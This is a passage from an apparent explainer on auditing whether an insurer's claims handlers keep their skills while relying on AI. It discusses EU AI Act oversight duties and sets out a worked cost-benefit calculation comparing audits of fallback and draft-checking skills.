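An audit could provide better evidence of competence, though the Act does not require one. A good group average may not be enough, because Article 26 concerns the individuals who carry out oversight, and an average can hide an incompetent overseer. The Commission must issue guidelines on the article, which may clarify what organizations should do.

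The insurer's claims system is probably not high-risk, since the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. But employment is a high-risk field, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes, so using an AI system to mark individual handlers' work could bring the audit under the high-risk rules. This would be much less likely if people did the marking and the insurer reported only group results.

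### Whether an audit is worth its cost

Suppose that writing 60 cases takes the insurer 120 hours, having experts agree on the answers takes 60, testing 40 handlers takes 20 and marking their 240 decisions takes 40. At $60 an hour, those 240 hours cost $14,400. The audit is worth that much if

p × d × r × H > C,

where p is the chance of a serious loss of skill, d is the chance that the audit detects it, r is the share of the harm that the response would prevent, and H is the expected harm if nobody noticed. C is the cost of the audit, including the expected cost of the response and of false alarms.

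The answer depends heavily on which claim about its handlers the insurer tests. An outage might last five days and happen once in ten years. If handlers decide 500 insurance claims during the outage and their accuracy has fallen from 80 to 55 percent, they will make 125 extra mistakes. Handlers check drafts every day, however. If they used to fix four of the 12 bad drafts in every hundred and now fix two, the insurer will make 1,000 extra mistakes a year. The table assumes that each mistake costs $1,000.

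| | Fallback claim | Checking claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year (H) | $12,500 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance of a serious loss (p) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the audit detects it (d) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Share of harm prevented (r) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of the audit per year | About $1,700 | $120,000 |

On these assumptions, the insurer should not audit the fallback claim at all, since even a repeat audit with the cases already written would take 60 hours and cost $3,600. An audit of checking would be worth running even if it cost three times as much as the first fallback audit. The probabilities are guesses, but the two results are so far apart that more careful guesses would be unlikely to reverse their order. The result for the fallback claim would change if outages were common or a single mistake could kill someone.

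The insurer could also skip the audit and have all 40 handlers practise without AI. At an hour a month each, that would take 480 hours a year, twice as long as the first audit. Auditing first may take less time if the handlers are likely to have kept their skills, but if they have almost certainly lost them, the insurer should go straight to practice.

An audit is also a waste of money if no result would change what the organization does, for example because it would close its claims desk during an AI outage and wait for service to resume. An organization shouldn't run an audit that is too small to detect a loss that would matter, or one whose results it can't keep out of decisions about pay and promotion. A firm with five claims handlers may be unable to hide anyone's result in a group average, and might do better to let them practise together and discuss their mistakes without recording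 a score.
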